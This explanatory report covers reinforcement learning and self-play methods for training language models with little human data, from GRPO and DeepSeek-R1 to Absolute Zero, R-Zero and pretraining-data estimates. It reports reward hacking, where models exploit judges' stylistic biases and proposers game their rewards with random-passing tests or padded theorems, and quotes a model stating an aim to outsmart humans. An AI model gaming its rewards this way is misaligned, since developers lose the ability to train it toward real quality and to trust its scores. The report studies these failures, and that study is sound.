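Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. Training makes the two right answers more likely and the other six less likely. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the method reinforces rare successes more strongly.

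The weights θ then change to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip stops a single batch of answers from raising the objective any further once ρ_i has moved too far from 1. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but didn't limit how far the model could eventually move.

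If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the question then contributes only through the penalty term. The paper's training procedure sets such groups aside and waits for a full batch of answers with nonzero advantages.

This is why hard questions take so much compute. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight contains no success 92 percent of the time, and a group of 64 still contains none 53 percent of the time. More compute helps by allowing larger groups. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than they use with PPO, and that dropping the second network saves memory. GRPO's advantage over PPO is mainly its lower computing cost. In DeepSeek's own comparison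 on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of training a model to reason with these rewards alone. Guo and colleagues trained it from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, so it saw no demonstrations of how to reason after pretraining. They suspected that human examples would limit the model, partly because written solutions tend to leave out the steps where people check or reconsider their work. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, but it didn't score the reasoning itself.

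The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. The model also began writing much longer responses, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped. Raising the limit required no grading, but it was a human decision and part of the research loop.

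The result shows that developers can leave out human demonstrations and human grades at this stage and still get a very large improvement. It does not show that the model learned to reason from nothing, because its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. A later section discusses how much RL added to what the base model had learned.

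R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, produced text that was hard to read, and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek fixed these problems in a second model, DeepSeek-R1, this time with human help. The team gathered thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero answer each several times, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then produced more rewrites modeled on theirs, and people checked the results. DeepSeek warns in the preprint that the first-person style of R1's reasoning reflects these choices and shouldn't lead users to think the model has humanlike intelligence.

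The team fine-tuned the base model on this data and then ran RL with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly reduced performance. The team then fine-tuned the model again, adding writing and other general material, and ran a final round of RL that combined exact checks with reward models.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on the rewritten reasoning | Final R1 |
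|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate in open-ended chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1's final mathematics score was barely higher than R1-Zero's, and its science score was lower. The large gains were in following instructions and in chat, where the training used human rewrites and model judges, so it still took people to make the model pleasant to use. But this took only thousands of examples, compared with 5.3 million graded answers, and the annotators' work did not have to grow with the length of the RL run.

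### AlphaProof and proof checking

A proof checker can verify every step of a proof, which DeepSeek's answer-matching could not do. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language called Lean. In Lean, a user or a program builds a proof by applying tactics, small commands that each transform what remains to be proved. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, then verifies the finished proof. The kernel needs no answer key, so it can check a proof of any statement written in Lean.

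*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the training in detail. A network with 3 billion parameters first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. After that it learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it chose tactics instead of moves and estimated the steps remaining instead of predicting the winner. It lost one point for each tactic it used, which favoured short proofs.

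A theorem prover needs a supply of theorems to train on, whereas AlphaZero could start every game from the same opening position. People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so the AlphaProof team trained a language model to translate problems into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to provide the initial training data. To improve the translator, the team had AlphaProof try to prove that its translations were equivalent to expert ones, and added those that were proved equivalent to the training data. The translator eventually turned about 1 million human-written problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem.

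Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the final translator got 60 percent right on its first attempt. These errors mattered little in training because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and Lean checked the result either way, so no person graded any of the proofs. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewards, and for the same reason the training system gave priority to statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. Main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the translations took about 100,000 more.

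Translation errors matter much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the person intended. For the 2024 IMO, experts therefore translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five human contestants solved, after two to three days of computation on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

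AlphaProof was still training during those days. For each hard problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on them with RL before returning to the original. On a set of past IMO problems, it solved 33 percent with two TPU-minutes of search per problem, 44 percent with 12 TPU-hours, and 58 percent with 500 TPU-days of this extra training. With a reliable checker, the team could solve more problems by using more computation, without additional grading, although the last 14 points took about a thousand times as much computation as the 12 TPU-hour search.

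Hubert and colleagues say their results concern competition problems, which use a fixed set of concepts. Research mathematics also involves inventing concepts and deciding which questions are interesting, and Lean provides no reward for either.

### Judging answers that have no exact check

There is no answer key or proof for a resignation letter or a travel plan, but developers can ask a language model to judge it. They often give the model a rubric, a list of criteria that replaces a vague question about quality with narrower ones, such as whether the letter mentions a notice period. A person may write one rubric for a whole type of task, or a model may write one for each task. A self-rewarding model writes answers, scores them itself, and then trains to favor its best-scoring answers over its worst.

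It seems odd that a model could improve by marking its own work. The usual explanation is that checking must be more reliable than producing, as when someone who could not solve a crossword can see that a proposed solution fits. The exact requirement is a little weaker. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are right, and the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The fraction of accepted answers that are right is

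$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If a judge accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises the percentage that are right. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so the training set is 67 percent right instead of 40 percent.

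But a model tends to make the same mistakes when it judges answers as when it writes them. Say that 40 of the 60 wrong answers rest on a misconception that the judge shares, so it accepts 90 percent of those as well. It now accepts 36 right answers, 36 with the misconception, and 6 others. Right answers rise from 40 to 46 percent of the set, but so do answers with the misconception. Repeating the process can remove the other errors, but right answers and answers with the misconception would stay equally common, so accuracy would level off at 50 percent. Taking a majority vote over many sampled answers has the same weakness, because a mistake that the model makes most of the time wins the vote.

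### G-Zero

Two papers from 2026 try to keep a judge's limits from capping how well a model can learn open-ended tasks. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge during training. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a short hint. A second model, the solver, answers the request once without the hint and once with it. The solver is then trained by direct preference optimization to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it learns to write such answers without one.

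The proposer earns reward for hints that make a difference. Let q be the request, h the hint, and a_1 to a_T the tokens of the answer written without the hint. The measure is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

where π is the probability that the solver assigns to a token. If the solver would have written the same thing anyway, the hint changes nothing and δ is near zero. If the hint makes the original answer look less likely, δ is positive. In the pairs that Huang and colleagues used for training, δ averaged around 0.05, which means that the hint made each token of the original answer about 5 percent less likely.

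After two rounds, the average score across seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2 to 12.4 percent, even though less than a tenth of its training pairs were about mathematics. These gains are modest and fall well short of supporting the paper's conclusion that models can improve "completely independent of human ground truth".

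The method's weakness is that δ measures how much a hint changes an answer but not whether the change is an improvement, so a confident but misleading hint could score well. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the method, but the guarantee weakens as more pairs have the wrong winner, and nothing in the training loop measures how many do. They also discarded the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give away the answer.

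### J-Zero

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but trains it along with the other models. A proposer earns reward for tasks on which the solver scores badly and loses reward for repeating itself. The solver earns reward for answers that the judge scores highly. In each round, the judge then learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it.

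Half of these pairs compare the solver's answer with the proposer's answer to the same task. The solver's should be better, since only the solver has trained to answer tasks. The other half compare the solver's ordinary answer with one that the models build by splitting the task into three to five parts, solving each and combining the results. The judge's own scores are not used to choose the winner, which is meant to stop the judge from reinforcing its own biases.

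| Average score, Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a judge that keeps learning | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The version with a frozen judge improved as fast as the full version for three rounds and then levelled off, as expected once the solver's answers differ in ways the judge cannot detect. The full version was still improving after ten rounds, but most of the total gain came from training against the frozen judge. On a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, J-Zero added only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones, so the method's success may depend heavily on the starting model.

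"Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the training loop. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers built its preference data with help from people. J-Zero therefore still depends on human preferences, but only as an initial input.

Chu and colleagues also used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check whether their pairs had the right winner. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9 percent of the pairs that compared solver with proposer, but only 21.1 percent of those that compared a combined answer with an ordinary one. The solver was still too weak to solve the parts of a task, so combining its answers to them made the result worse. With equal numbers of each kind, only about 55 percent of the judge's training pairs were right, barely above chance. Agreement on the combined-answer pairs passed 50 percent in the fourth round and later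 reached 70 to 80 percent, while agreement on the solver-proposer pairs fell to about 66 percent as the tasks got harder.

A judge that learns from such labels can drift away from what people want without anyone noticing, because its standards and the solver's answers change together. J-Zero's judge apparently did not drift, since its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.6 to 94.0 percent over the ten rounds. But RM-Bench is a fixed test whose labels come from outside the loop, and developers will still need such a test to rule out drift.

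Progress on open-ended tasks is hard to measure for the same reason that models are hard to train on them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, two rounds of G-Zero lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AlpacaEval from 8.9 to 8.5. When Chu and colleagues trained the same model with G-Zero, its score on the same benchmark rose from 12.9 to 18.4. The two teams trained the model separately and used different models to judge the answers. Chu and colleagues also reported each method's best version before its benchmark average began to fall. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results, but a disagreement this large suggests treating gains of a few points on such benchmarks with caution.

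### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training finds answers that score well without being good. RL strengthens whatever earns reward, so if a particular style fools a judge that is initially right 95 percent of the time, the model will produce more and more of that style until the judge is often wrong.

RM-Bench measures one such weakness, a judge's preference for elaborate style. In its easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does. Before any further training, J-Zero's judge chose wrongly in 2.6 percent of the easy pairs and 14.9 percent of the hard ones. A solver training against that judge could therefore raise its score by making the style of a flawed answer more elaborate. Ten rounds of J-Zero reduced the error rate on hard pairs to about 10 percent.

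People usually close these loopholes one at a time. Huang and colleagues penalised hints longer than about 200 characters because the proposer could otherwise inflate δ with verbose text. They also discarded answers that repeated themselves, echoed the prompt or were more than two and a half times as long as the alternative. Each filter takes little compute and runs automatically, but someone first had to anticipate or notice the loophole. If new loopholes keep appearing as models get stronger, people will have to keep finding and closing them.

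DeepSeek dealt with the problem mostly by limiting its use of neural reward models. It used none for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale RL. The final round of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used reward models for general tasks only in the last 400, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, R1-Zero, which was graded by exact checks, had trained for 10,400 steps. Where DeepSeek could not get a reliable reward, it went back to paying people to write examples.

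## How can training tasks be made without human authors?

An automatic checker can grade millions of attempts, but training also requires problems to attempt. Even AlphaProof started from problems that people had written. Unless a program could write new ones, people would have to write more whenever a model became too capable to learn from the existing problems.

### Environments and the people who build them

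Tasks that require an AI agent to act also need an environment to act in. AppWorld, which is used to train and test agents, simulates everyday apps, including Venmo for payments and Splitwise for shared bills, and the agent operates them by writing code. Each task adds databases of an imaginary person's records, an instruction, and tests that check whether the agent followed it. The task's designer has to know what the starting records permit, choose a worthwhile change to make, and write tests that a model can't pass by a shortcut. According to Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) in *Explorer-Zero*, AppWorld's creators reported spending five months of human effort generating its data.

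Developers also buy this kind of work. The high pay advertised for expert contractors and investors' valuation of Mercor suggest strong demand, but neither shows how much an environment costs.

Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments and sells them to AI developers, argues that good environments are now the bottleneck. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) say in *Sweatshop data is over* that low-paid contractors doing narrow tasks were enough while models were learning the basics. They argue that teaching a model a whole job will require full-time specialists to spend months designing each environment. An environment for infrastructure engineering, for example, would have to test whether a system stays secure and keeps running when parts of it fail, whereas most coding rewards at the time checked only whether code passed simple tests. As historical evidence, they cite AlphaGo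 Zero, which used more compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go. GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program, which they attribute mainly to what it had trained on.

That comparison supports the claim that training material determines what a model can do. It doesn't show that specialists must make the material, because almost nobody wrote GPT-3's training text to train a model. Mechanize also has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

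Besiroglu and colleagues expect environments to stay valuable as models improve, just as games engage players at every level. ChinaTalk, however, reports that environments lose value as models improve. Unlike Go, a fixed list of office tasks has no opponent that improves with the learner, so researchers have tried to supply one by training a model to write the tasks.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one language model as both proposer and solver, with a Python interpreter as the referee.

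Every task starts from a program, an input, and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list, the input is [4, 9, 7] and the output is 7. Hiding one of the three parts gives a task:

- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input, and has to work out the output.
- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that fits. Here [7, 12] is as good as the original, because the interpreter simply runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
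- In an induction task, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The interpreter marks the program on pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that just lists the known answers fails.

For the first two types, the proposer looks at several past examples and writes a program and an input that differ from them. The interpreter runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a package that could damage the machine, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the program's output becomes the answer key, so neither a person nor the model has to know the answer in advance. The solver then makes several attempts, and the interpreter marks them.

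The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeeded, but earns nothing if they all succeeded or all failed. Both roles lose points for badly formatted responses, and training adjusts the same weights for both. The first run began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

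They compared the results with models that other teams had trained by RL on human-curated problems. Two of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero and AceCoder, started from the same pretrained models as Absolute Zero:

| Starting model | Training | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
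| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero seems roughly on par with training on human problems, which is impressive for a system that wrote all its own exercises. In the paper's main comparison, it beat the best earlier model by 50.4 to 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. When both started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on human problems led by 1.8 points. Absolute Zero's mathematics scores rose by 11 to 15 points, which is perhaps more surprising because every exercise was about code.

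The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on human-written problems. The Llama model also produced some reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

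### Why the proposer earns most for moderately hard tasks

A task is most informative for the model solving it when the model's chance of success, p, is one half, because the variance of the result, p(1 − p), is greatest there. The model learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails. When a model plays Go against itself, the odds stay even automatically, but a model that proposes tasks needs a reward for choosing ones the solver has an even chance of solving.

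Absolute Zero's reward looks as if it favours almost impossible tasks, since 1 − p is largest when p is tiny. However, the proposer gets nothing when all n attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its average reward is therefore

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26.

| Solver's true success rate | Variance of its reward | Chance that eight attempts all get the same result | Proposer's average reward |
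|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 92% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.19 | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.10 |

Other systems reward the proposer with 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when p is 50 percent. The choice of reward probably doesn't matter much. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for tasks, the plain 7B model's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so it kept most of its seven-point gain.

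### Self-play on software repositories

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that Absolute Zero, which trains only with a Python interpreter, could learn all the intricacies of Python but not what real codebases contain. Their own system trains on existing software repositories instead.

A single model again acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a repository with its required software installed but no instructions for testing it. It explores the code, chooses some of the repository's tests, works out how to run them, then removes or reverts code so that some of them fail. It also deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver receives the damaged repository and the changes that would restore those tests, which specify what the repaired code has to do. The solver earns +1 if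 all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

Automatic checks replace a human reviewer. The tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail on the damaged code. Restoring any one damaged file must also fix at least one failing test, so that no change is irrelevant. The system erases the repository's history before the solver starts, so the solver can't look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before marking, so editing a test doesn't help. When a repair fails, the system uses the resulting code as a new bug, which is often more realistic.

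The starting model had 32 billion parameters and no previous RL training. Over 150 training steps, its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model stayed ahead of a comparison model that trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests. This is better evidence for model-written tasks than the Absolute Zero comparison, because both runs used the same starting model and settings. But there was only one pair of runs, and the benchmarks' typical standard error is around 2 points.

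How much the solver learned depended on the proposer's instructions. When Wei and colleagues just asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. The best results came from telling the proposer either to remove large pieces of code or to undo past changes from the repository's history, which brought back mistakes that human programmers had once made. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty worked barely better than rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that the measured success rate is too noisy to learn from. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right half the time can easily produce anything from two to six successes.

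### Stepping stones to unsolved theorems

AlphaProof used a fixed language model to write variants of a hard problem. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) also trained the model that writes the problems, and ran self-play for much longer than earlier work with language models. They measured how many of 3,323 Lean theorems a 7-billion-parameter prover could eventually solve.

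In each round, the solver attempts every theorem eight times. For each theorem the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one, and Lean checks the solver's attempts at both. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores each invented theorem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the solver's attempts at the invented theorem that succeed. The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent for the solver.

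The small prover eventually solved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each, but it had the advantage of training on these same theorems for many rounds. The comparison with ordinary RL is more informative. Ordinary RL never solved 1,346 of the theorems in a run of 4 million attempts. Self-play had solved almost 10 percent of those after 8 million attempts, and it was making progress on them from the start.

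When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer found an easy way to make theorems harder, which was to write long conclusions made of many statements joined by "or". Fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems had an "or" in their conclusions, but the share among the invented theorems rose above 80 percent, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. These theorems were suitably difficult and the solver proved many of them, but they didn't help it with the targets.

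Curves fitted to the runs suggest that the share of theorems solved would level off at 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. The fits vary by about 1.1 points, so the guide's long-run benefit may be small. Connecting the invented theorems to unsolved ones mattered more. A proposer that wrote theorems without seeing any targets did no better than ordinary RL. Even the full method would apparently leave about a third of the theorems unsolved, however long it ran.

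### Tasks from exploring a simulated world

*Tool-R0* (2026) applies the proposer-solver method to tool use. The proposer writes a user's question, a set of tools and the correct call to one of them, and the solver learns to produce that call. The paper reports that the resulting agents outperform agents trained with full supervision. A single tool call is fairly easy to specify in advance, but in a longer task, such as collecting everyone's share of a bill across several apps, a proposer often can't tell from the starting state which tasks are possible.

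Explorer-Zero's proposer shows that a task is achievable by completing it. It explores the environment, declares a task and then carries it out. The system saves the state of the environment after each subtask and again at the end. The solver starts from the same initial state and succeeds if it ends up making the same changes. A solver that follows the instruction in a reasonable but different way may therefore fail the check.

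The saved subtasks also allow partial credit. A solver that fails the task but completes two of its three subtasks gets a reward of 0.67. With all-or-nothing rewards, the solver would learn nothing from a group of eight failures, as with GRPO. Towards the end of training, about 22 percent of the solver's attempts received no reward, compared with 39 percent when Liu and colleagues removed the subtasks. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time, plus small bonuses for subtasks and for using a variety of actions.

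| Success rate (%) | Before training | Explorer-Zero | RL on human-written tasks | Explorer-Zero, then RL on human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), 4B model | 17.14 | 85.07 | 95.71 | 98.57 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks), 4B model | 7.03 | 42.92 | 49.63 | 63.26 |
| AppWorld, 30B model | 25.15 | 59.67 | 62.65 | 69.20 |

On AppWorld, the gap between self-play and human-written tasks is about 3 points, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations. On the other two benchmarks, the gaps are 11 and 7 points. The last column suggests that the two sources of tasks complement each other, but the combined runs added 200 steps of self-play to their RL on human tasks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

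The proposer needed to act in the environment. When it wrote AppWorld tasks from a description alone, with the solver's most common final state as the answer key, the resulting agent scored 29.46. Letting the proposer act raised the score to 45.83, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.67.

### Why self-play stalls

AlphaZero could play itself for as long as its developers liked, because the only way to keep winning was to play better Go. When one model proposes tasks for another to solve, however, the proposer can earn its full reward while teaching the solver nothing. Wei and colleagues give the example of a test that passes at random 20 percent of the time. Whatever the solver does, it succeeds at about the rate that earns the proposer its full reward. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't solve the problem, because the proposer can make the result depend on the exact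 text of the solver's code in an effectively random way.

A proposer might also find a single way to adjust difficulty, such as changing the length of the numbers in a multiplication. It could then lengthen the numbers as the solver improves, keeping its own reward high while the solver learns only multiplication. Something similar happened in practice with Bailey and colleagues' long theorems. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should limit this kind of self-play, keep the proposer close to its original instructions, and base its tasks on large amounts of varied, real data. Following this advice would make it harder to improve models simply by using more compute for self-play.

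*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that worked at first but later went badly wrong. A proposer model writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so no program can calculate the answers. Instead, the solver model's most common answer serves as the answer key, and the proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts match it. After the first three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model had gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning.

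In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the method for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks started at 46.17, rose to 49.10 in round three, and fell to 34.60 by round ten.

Many of the questions had no correct answer, because they were ambiguous, contradictory or missing a condition. Li and colleagues had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions on which 30 to 80 percent of the solver's attempts agree, lowered the fifth-round share further, to 27.64 percent. This is probably because a solver gives scattered answers to meaningless questions as well as hard ones.

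To test whether invalid questions caused the decline, Li and colleagues took a set of 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and made a second set with the invalid ones repaired. The untrained model scored 46.17, a model trained on the original set scored 46.54, and one trained on the repaired set scored 49.91. The invalid questions therefore removed nearly all of the benefit of training, but they didn't lower the score below the untrained model's, so one round of training on them doesn't explain a fall of more than 11 points. Repeated rounds must have compounded the damage or added other problems.

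One of those problems was repetition. In the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5 percent of the sampled training questions. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording, but the proposer could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same type of question, and the method counted the most common type as 22 groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the penalty also compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to the same tasks in later rounds without being penalised.

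Researchers have tried several remedies. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several solvers and rewards the proposer partly for questions the solvers disagree on. R-Diverse compares the reasoning skills that questions require, including across rounds. In Li and colleagues' five-round comparison, R-Diverse peaked at 49.82, only slightly above R-Zero's 49.10.

Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, reached 51.64. It first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, then penalises the proposer for any question the solver rejects in more than half of nine attempts. To catch repetition, a frozen copy of the starting model compares each question with eight others, and the proposer earns nothing if any of them is essentially the same task. A question passes about 43 percent of the time if 10 percent of the other questions are of the same type, but only 6 percent of the time if 30 percent are. R-Quest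 performed best in the tenth and last round, when it scored 5.75 points above the starting model. So the collapse isn't inevitable, but ten rounds is a short run, and the solver learned to recognise bad questions from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled.

The solver can also halt the process. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a different RL method, its attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from.

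There is less evidence about forgetting. R-Zero's final score shows that the model lost abilities during training, but either forgetting or learning from wrong answers could have caused the loss. A sudden drop in the solver's reward isn't a reliable sign of forgetting either. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports sharp drops whenever a new batch of questions arrives, and attributes them to harder questions. R-Quest mixes some of its original examples into every round to keep the solver from losing its ability to spot invalid questions. Bailey and colleagues' solver kept improving on its target theorems throughout training, so long runs don't necessarily cause forgetting.

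### What people still supplied

All these systems started from a pretrained language model and used prompts that people wrote. They differ in what else they needed and how long their developers ran them. Steps and rounds vary in size between systems, so the run lengths are not directly comparable.

| System | Other inputs from people or outside models | How long improvement lasted |
|---|---|---|
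| Absolute Zero | Python, the three task types, safety rules for programs | 7B and 14B models still improving after 200 steps; 3B model levelled off |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Repositories with their tests and histories, installed software, validity checks | Steady gains over 150 steps |
| Self-guided self-play | A model already trained to write Lean proofs, 3,323 target theorems, the guide's scoring rules, 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini | Still solving new theorems after 200 rounds, but slowing |
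| Explorer-Zero | The simulated worlds, rules for comparing their states | Not directly comparable; 200 steps before RL on human-written tasks |
| R-Zero | The filter and the repetition penalty | 3 rounds, then decline |
| R-Quest | R-Zero's filter, labels from GPT-5.6 Sol | All 10 rounds |

Nearly everything in the middle column is initial human input, since it doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks generated. Developers may have to supply some of it again as models improve. To write the guide's scoring rules, Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the theorems it produced, and added instructions against the flaws they found. They expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training the guide on which invented theorems led to solutions.

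The environments are a bigger obstacle. Explorer-Zero removed the need for people to write tasks and tests for AppWorld, but people had already built AppWorld. A developer that wanted to train an agent for hospital administration would need a simulated hospital. With methods like these, human work might grow with the number of kinds of work a model has to learn rather than the number of tasks. Liu and colleagues mention two recent systems, GenEnv and SPADE, in which models generate the environments too. Python and Lean can guarantee that a generated program or proof does what the checker reports, but nothing comparable guarantees that a generated hospital behaves like a real one.

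## Can computation replace human text in pretraining?

Every language-model system described so far started from a model pretrained on human text. Larger models need more text. A common rule for dividing a training budget is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

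If human text runs short, developers could use computation to make up the shortfall in two ways. They could extract more from existing text by having a model rewrite it, or they could generate data with new structure, which need not come from human text.

### How much human text is left

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its September 2025 report *AI in 2030* that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text. Training datasets for leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. If this growth continues, the largest training runs could use all of that text before 2030.

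In *Will we run out of data?*, published for Epoch a year earlier, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) gave a similar range. Their central estimate was 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. They gave an 80 percent chance that training would fully use this text at some point between 2026 and 2032. According to The Living Library, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still cites those dates.

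Epoch's first estimate, in 2022, was far lower, at about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Epoch expected this text to run out by 2024. *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a summary of that work, gives a range of 2023 to 2027. This was too pessimistic, mainly because researchers found ways to use more of the text that already existed. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models also benefited from several passes over the same text, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

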